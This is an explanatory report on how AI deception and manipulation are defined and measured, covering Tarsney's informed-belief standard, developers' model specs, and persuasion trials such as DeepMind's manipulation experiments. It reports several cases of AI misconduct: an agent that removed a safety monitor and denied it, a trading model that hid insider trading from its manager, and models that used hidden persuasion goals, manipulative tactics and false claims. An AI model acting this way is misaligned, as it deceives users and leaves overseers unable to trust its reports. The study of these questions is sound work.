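Tarsney's own definition covers misleading truths as well as falsehoods, and does not depend on what the speaker believes or intends. A person is in what he calls *semi-ideal conditions* on a question if they have been shown all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet, and have had enough time to think about it. A statement is *deceptive* if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and *manipulative* if it tends to do the same to their choices.

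Suppose a buyer wonders whether a phone will still receive security updates in four years. Before asking, she puts the probability at 0.5. If she had seen everything the manufacturer and reviewers had published and thought it over, she would put it at 0.7. Her initial belief is therefore 0.2 away from her informed belief, and an answer is deceptive if it tends to leave her further away than that.

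An answer that lowers her belief to 0.4 is deceptive because it leaves her 0.3 away. One that raises it to 0.85 is not, because although she is now too confident, she is only 0.15 away. If the assistant told her that updates were guaranteed, her belief might rise to 0.95. That answer would be deceptive because, although it moves her in the right direction, it overshoots and leaves her 0.25 away.

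Tarsney suggests that a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, would work more generally. If *q* is the informed belief and *p* is the belief after the statement, the divergence for a yes-or-no question is

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

It is 0 when the two beliefs match, and it grows very quickly as *p* approaches an unjustified certainty.

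| Belief after the answer | Difference from 0.7 | Divergence from 0.7 | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0.20 | 0.082 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.184 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.072 | No |
| 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.115 | Only by divergence |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.324 | Yes |

The choice of measure can change the verdict, as it does at 0.88, and it also changes which answer is worse. The discouraging answer that leaves the buyer at 0.4 misleads her more than the one that leaves her at 0.95 when measured by simple difference, but false certainty is much worse when measured by divergence. A tester should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

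Tarsney compares people's beliefs with what they would endorse, not with the truth, because he wants to avoid paternalism. If deceiving meant leading people away from the truth or the evidence, a system could hide a vaccine's side effects from people who would overreact to them and still count as honest, because they would end up with accurate beliefs about the vaccine's safety. On Tarsney's definition, the system has deceived anyone who would have reached a different view after seeing the full information.

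A drawback of this approach is that semi-ideal conditions don't guarantee that people reason well. If someone would still think the earth was flat after seeing all the evidence, a true statement that weakened this belief would count as deceiving them.

Limiting the information to what is public also causes a problem. Suppose the shop's unpublished tests show that the phone lacks 5G, but every public source wrongly lists 5G as a feature. An assistant that truthfully reported the tests would move the firm away from the belief it would endorse after reading the public sources, so the assistant would seem to count as deceiving the firm. Adding whatever the speaker knows to the information would solve this, but a tester would then have to establish what the speaker knows. Adding only the records available to the assistant might be enough.

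Honest mistakes also count as deception under Tarsney's definition. In version C, if the manufacturer's website correctly says that the phone lacks 5G, the assistant's "yes" is deceptive even though it accurately repeats a normally reliable record. Tarsney can accept this because he regards deception in his sense as a form of misleadingness and leaves open whether a system's mental states matter to blame. European consumer law treats a trader's honest mistake similarly. A regulator could use his definition to decide which statements a shop must correct, then consider how careful the shop was before deciding whether to punish it. But a headline reporting that a model "deceived" 10% of its users would give most readers the wrong idea.

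The most practical difficulty is finding out what people would believe if they knew more. A direct test would compare what people believe before reading the model's answers, what they believe afterward, and what they endorse after extended research, repeated for many people and questions. Tarsney estimates that testing a single model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, and developers can cheaply produce new variants of it. He calls such testing "not remotely realistic" on a large scale.

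How long testing takes depends on the question. A tester can find out what a buyer would believe about 5G just by showing the buyer the manufacturer's specifications. Finding out what a voter would think of a tax plan after studying it properly would take far longer, which is one reason trials on people, such as Google DeepMind's, usually measure something simpler.

Tarsney proposes automating most of the work with *defensive systems*, AI systems that assess other systems' statements and add missing context. Their developers could collect the results of careful human research once for each generation of AI, and reward a defensive system for comments that bring people closer to those results. He would also require AI-generated content to include the name of the model, the prompt and the unedited output, so that the defensive system could check whether someone had asked for a misleading answer.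 The plan relies on a machine's prediction of people's informed beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves, so if the prediction is wrong, the defensive system will itself mislead people in Tarsney's sense.

### Developers' written rules

AI companies also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

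A model's truthfulness is easiest to check when the model describes its own actions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A log of the agent's actions is enough to show that the denial was false. Checking whether a model is truthful about what it knows requires an estimate of its beliefs, such as the one in the MASK benchmark.

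An earlier version of the Spec contained two different standards. Under the heading "Do not lie", OpenAI (2025) told the model not to mislead people by making "intentionally untrue statements" or by "deliberately withholding information" that would materially change their understanding. Both phrases imply that the model can intend things. But in a section on uncertainty, OpenAI ranked a confident wrong answer below every other outcome, including a hedged wrong answer and no answer, without mentioning intent. An example in the preceding section, on when to ask for clarification, resembles the blank product record. A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label, while replying that the pill looks like ibuprofen counts as a violation.

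OpenAI's examples of lying didn't always fit the words "intentionally untrue". In one, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI classed the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a white lie. Yet in the approved reply, the model admits that nobody can predict what she will do. A model in that position doesn't believe that she won't forgive him, so on the traditional definition it hasn't lied about whether she will. It has claimed a confidence it doesn't have, which is closer to what Frankfurt calls bullshit.

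Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In a new passage that comes close to Tarsney's standard, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately". But OpenAI uses this idea to describe good help, not to define deception, and it warns the model not to treat a predicted decision as one the user has already made.

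Another new rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if a task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. A model that sends a false tip to the police because it thinks the website is part of an exercise would break this rule even if it did not intend to fool anyone.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants its Claude models to have, relies more explicitly on belief. Anthropic asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and never to try to create a false impression, whether through false statements or a misleading selection of true ones. It also asks Claude to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match the evidence. Calibration can be assessed without knowing what Claude intends, unlike the rule about false impressions, which concerns what Claude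 tries to do.

These rules have opposite results for a model that has no beliefs or intentions. It could never break OpenAI's 2025 rule against intentionally untrue statements, however many falsehoods it produced. But if it can make sincere assertions, it would break Anthropic's rule with every one, even the true ones, because it would never believe what it asserted. The companies' rules on uncertainty and calibration avoid both results. They are also easier to use in training, since graders can compare a model's confidence with the facts but can't see its intentions.

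### Evaluations of strategic deception

Researchers who test for "strategic deception" usually include an attempt in the definition. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defined the term in 2023 as attempting to systematically cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish some outcome. This is close to Park and colleagues' definition, but the word "attempting" means that testers must look for an attempt to deceive, whether or not anyone believes the model. Under this definition, a model that misleads people without trying to has not strategically deceived them.

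*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* uses a stricter definition, in which the model must also consider the belief false. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* does not require an attempt. Two evaluations can therefore both report "deception" when one counted attempts and the other counted effects.

The difference matters for the experiment in which a model managing a share portfolio traded on inside information and then hid this from its manager. The model's written reasoning about avoiding suspicion looks like evidence of an attempt to deceive, but a tester could get better evidence by also running the experiment with a legal trade that the model had no reason to hide. If the model misreported its trades just as often in that version, it would be hard to argue that it did so to conceal anything.

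## Measuring effects on people, and scoring one statement by every definition

Researchers can test whether talking to a model changes people's opinions without knowing what the model intends. They ask people for their opinions, randomly assign them to talk to the model or do something else, and then ask again. This measures the model's effect on people, which its written reasoning can't show, but it doesn't by itself show that the model deceived or manipulated anyone.

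### Google DeepMind's trials

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with its model Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India, and each considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some had to say whether the police should use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

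Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 and then learned more in one of three ways. One group read cards that favoured one side. A second group chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The third group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

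The table shows how many people who began on the opposite side changed sides, calculated from the study's counts.

| Question | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers had another language model search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a hidden goal. Yet the participants who discussed public policy with the two models didn't differ significantly in their opinions, petition signing or donations.

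This doesn't prove that the tactics had no effect. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that they could have lowered the share of people changing sides by as much as 3 percentage points or raised it by as much as 9. On health, the model with the instructions changed significantly more minds than the model with only a hidden goal. But the researchers counted cues only on public policy, so we don't know whether the tactics made the difference. The model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards on health, perhaps because participants found it repetitive, or because the cards quoted what looked like reviews from other users.

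Participants who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, while those who heard attacks on other groups were more likely to. The model may have used appeals to fear when someone was already resisting, so we can't conclude that these appeals made people harder to persuade.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as *deliberately* getting round a person's capacity to reason, and deception as *deliberately* causing false beliefs. But neither of their main measurements shows that a model acted deliberately. They define an appeal to fear, for example, as exaggerating a danger or making one up, and a model can exaggerate a danger because it is misinformed. A change of opinion is even weaker evidence of this, because good arguments also change opinions. They recognise this and call the effect "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

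Another experiment shows that a change in someone's beliefs can be weak evidence of the speaker's aim. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a model talk to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them didn't detectably weaken its effect on their beliefs, so the effect alone couldn't show which of the two it had been told to do. Telling it to persuade them without facts or arguments weakened the effect substantially.

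The best evidence of purpose in the DeepMind study comes from conversations with simulated participants. When the researchers asked the model to help someone decide, 1.9% of its responses contained manipulative cues. Giving it a hidden goal raised the figure to 22.3%, even without a request for such cues, and adding instructions to use manipulative tactics raised it to 64.5%. However, people who argue for a cause often appeal to fear, and a model that has learned to write like them may do so without working out that fear will help. The researchers could test this by comparing how often the model uses fear on people who disagree with it and on people who already agree completely. If it uses fear to persuade, it has no reason to frighten people who already agree.

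The percentages also depend on the model that looked for cues. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but 57% on a harder set of responses that an earlier version had flagged. Human experts agreed with it only slightly more than chance would predict. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably more reliable than either figure, as long as the model made similar mistakes in both conditions.

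### How persuasion can produce falsehoods

A model can become less truthful even if nobody rewards it for saying false things. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. They measured how far each conversation moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. They also used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers.

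Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Reward modelling also made models more persuasive. In this method, a second model predicts how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the system sends the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open-source models, which otherwise moved opinions by 7.3 points.

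Both methods tended to make the models less accurate. Reward modelling reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open-source models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on facts, and 78% of the time under other instructions. It was also more persuasive and much less accurate than the August 2024 version, but the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two.

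The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy applies only to some ways of making a model persuasive, including the two above. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without clearly changing how persuasive they were.

The likely explanation is that models persuade people by giving them a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. When told to focus on facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which at least nine would be inaccurate at the rate above. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, about two of them inaccurate. A model that keeps adding claims may run out of well-supported ones, and rewarding it only for persuasion does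 not discourage it from adding poorly supported ones.

On this explanation, falsehood is a by-product of persuasion. To test this, the researchers told one model to make up information. Its claims became less accurate, but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. The test is fairly weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people better than accurate ones, once they accounted for the total number of claims.

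A by-product of this kind can still count as deception. Suppose the system sends a voter an invented crime figure because the reward model predicts that it will change the voter's mind. The figure works only if the voter believes it, so the system intends that belief by Ward and co-authors' test. If the system doesn't believe the figure, it also meets Carson's belief condition. But the system doesn't need the figure to be false, and may have no view on whether it is.

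False claims seem to matter more when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o raised their belief in the theory by 11.9 points when told to argue for it. When it was also told to use only accurate arguments, the increase was 4.6 points, and the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The same instruction made little difference when the model argued against the theory. A fact-check rated 91% of these theories false, whereas there are usually true things to say on both sides of a political issue.

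The model also made far fewer false claims when told to be accurate, which shows that it could often identify which of its claims were doubtful. Many of the original claims were therefore probably negligent falsehoods in Evans and co-authors' sense. Yet even the more accurate version moved people towards theories that were nearly all false. A test that counted only false statements would miss some of this harm.

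### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most of these experiments, people agree to discuss a subject that the researchers have chosen, whereas in ordinary life they can choose what to discuss with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

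The covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations.

The comparison shows that the size of an effect is a poor guide to whether the persuasion was manipulative. The covert chatbot was the more obviously manipulative of the two, yet it hardly changed anyone's mind. The comparison doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion weaker, because the open conversation was about the policy from the start, while the covert chatbot could address it only once the subject came up.

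The effect of telling people what a chatbot is trying to do can also vary by setting. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants who saw the chatbot's aim and exact instructions before a conversation were less persuaded on all 60 British policy issues tested. When Costello and colleagues told people that a model would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, it was still about as persuasive. The experiments differed in subject and in how much participants learned about the chatbot, and either could explain the different results.

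Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds a similar gap between experiments and the wider world. In a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, AI models moved people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments. Such evidence would be hard to find, since a political campaign that used AI persuasion successfully would have little reason to say so. The eight-week experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers knew who had received the covert arguments and measured what happened.

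### The phone answer under each definition

The phone case shows how much a verdict depends on the definition. The table scores the assistant's "yes" under these assumptions:

- The assistant says "yes" about every phone because its training rewarded orders, and it intends customers to believe the answer.
- When a tester asks neutrally, it says "no" in version A, "I don't know" in version B and "yes" in version C. Except where a definition has its own test, these answers count as its beliefs.
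- The manufacturer's website correctly says that the phone lacks 5G, but the shop's records are normally reliable.
- The shop is the legal speaker, and its record is evidence of what it believes. In the row on consumer law, the buyer is a private customer.

The last column shows what changes if the assistant has no beliefs or intentions.

| Definition or legal category | A: record says no | B: record blank | C: record wrongly says yes | Without beliefs or intentions |
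|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, traditional definition | Yes | No | No | Never |
| Lying, Sorensen's definition | Yes | Yes | No | Always, if it can assert |
| Deceiving, traditional definition | Yes | No | No | Never |
| Deceiving, Carson's definition | Yes | Yes | No | Never |
| Deceiving, Ward and co-authors' behavioural tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Deceiving, if accidents count | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same |
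| Bullshit, if it means ignoring the record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Manipulation, Noggle's definition | Yes | Unclear | No | Never |
| Manipulation, Klenk's definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same, if a function can replace an aim |
| Deception, Park and colleagues' definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Deception, Kenton and co-authors' definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Negligent falsehood, for AI systems | Yes | If the risk of error is too high | No | Same |
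| Moving people away from their informed beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Fraud by the shop | If managers knew what it was doing | If managers knew what it was doing | No | Same |
| Negligent misrepresentation by the shop | Yes | Yes | No | Same |
| Misrepresentation that allows rescission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Misleading practice in consumer law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Manipulation banned by the EU's AI Act | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Same |

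In version A, every definition of lying, deceiving and manipulation gives the same verdict if the assistant has beliefs and intentions. The only doubts are about the AI Act's ban and about fraud, which depends on the shop's managers.

In Version B, the record is blank, so the assistant has no belief about whether the phone has 5G. Its statement meets the definitions that require only a lack of belief or a lack of good grounds, but not those that require a contrary belief. It is unclear whether the statement meets Noggle's definition, because the assistant has no view on 5G but may still be trying to make the customer surer than it thinks the customer should be.

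People may therefore agree about everything that happened in version B and still disagree about whether it was deception. More evidence about the assistant wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about whether a speaker who doesn't know the answer wrongs a listener in the same way as one who knows that what it says is false. The difference between these speakers may not matter much to a customer choosing a phone, but it matters a great deal to a developer, because an assistant that knows the answer needs a different correction from one that doesn't.

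Some of the verdicts on version C depend on why the assistant said "yes". This assistant would have said "yes" whatever the record showed. If it had instead based its answer on the record, four verdicts would change from "yes" to "no": bullshit, Ward and co-authors' test, Klenk's definition, and Park and colleagues' definition. The customer would hear the same answer and could still return the phone.

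The choice of definition can also change a test's main result. Suppose a tester asks an assistant whether each of 200 phones has 5G. In the first group, 100 phones are correctly recorded as having no 5G. In the second, 100 phones have blank records, and 20 of them lack 5G. If the assistant answers like the RLHF-trained model in Liang and colleagues' shop experiment, it will say "yes" for roughly 68 phones in the first group and 85 in the second, and about 17 of those 85 answers will be false.

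| What the tester counts as deception | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that contradict the record | 68 | 34% |
| False answers | 85 | 42.5% |
| Answers without support in the record | 153 | 76.5% |

Two testers could use the same conversations and publish rates that differ by more than a factor of two, even if neither made a mistake.

### What an evaluation should report

Testers can avoid much of this confusion by reporting separately whether a statement is false, whether it differs from what the speaker believes, whether it contains manipulative cues, how it affects people, and what evidence there is of the speaker's goals. Each result is useful for a different decision.

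| Result | How to measure it | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Compare answers with the facts | Which answers to correct and which customers to compensate |
| Departure from estimated belief | Compare answers to customers with answers to neutral questions | Whether to improve the assistant's information or its honesty |
| Manipulative cues | Have people and models look for defined tactics | Which tactics to prohibit or train away |
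| Effects on people | Compare randomly assigned groups before and after | Whether to release the system for a particular use, and how urgently to fix it |
| Evidence of goals | Change what the system would gain from misleading people | How closely to monitor it, and how far to trust a repair |

An overall score would not show what needs fixing. If the shop fills in its blank records, an assistant that follows them will give fewer false answers without becoming more honest. If the developer trains the assistant to admit ignorance, customers will get fewer false answers but may also get fewer useful ones. So a tester should also report how often the assistant says "I don't know".

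Trials on people need a more informative comparison than the cards in the DeepMind study. A group that talked to the same model without a hidden goal would help separate the effect of the goal from the effect of having a conversation. Some of the questions should also have known answers. The researchers could show that people changed their minds about facial recognition, but not that anyone formed a false belief. With a question about 5G, they could count the people who were right before the conversation and wrong afterwards.

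Such trials are expensive, but the DeepMind results give little reason to think that counting cues can replace them. The results from India also differed from those from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests a system in one country should be cautious about releasing it in another. Counting cues is still useful to someone who objects to the tactics themselves. For example, a shop might reasonably forbid its assistant to frighten customers even if frightening them never led to a sale.

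### What evidence of intent adds

Even when the goal is to protect customers from an effect, there may be a reason to ask what the system was trying to do. Tarsney, whose own definition leaves intent out, mentions that a system that intends to deceive may mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't. Knowing whether a system has intent, or something that works like it, would then help to predict what it will do in untested situations.

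Of the two assistants that illustrated Ward and co-authors' test, one was rewarded for saying "yes" and the other for orders. A tester can tell them apart by asking a question where "no" helps the sale, such as whether the phone has a known battery fault. The first assistant will probably say "yes" and lose the sale, while the second will say "no" whether or not the record lists a fault.

The two assistants need different fixes. For the first, a filter that checks every "yes" against the product record might be enough. With that filter in place, the second might avoid saying anything false about 5G and instead tell the customer how fast the phone is. Its developer would have to change what it is rewarded for and test it on questions the filter doesn't cover. If the assistant was wrong only because the record was faulty, as in an honest version of C, the shop should correct the record and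 not change the training.

The DeepMind trials show that the remedy can also depend on a person's intent. The model used cues in far fewer responses when it was not instructed to. A company that finds such an instruction in a customer's system should therefore remove it and deal with whoever wrote it. The remaining cues appeared even though the researchers had told the model not to deceive anyone, so removing them would require changing the model or the goal it was given.

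A tester can do all of this without showing that a model has intentions in the full human sense. Tarsney points out that the debate over what counts as a mental state is largely separate from what a system will do. Finding no evidence of a goal doesn't show that the assistant is safe, because a habit of saying "yes" can harm customers as much as a goal can.
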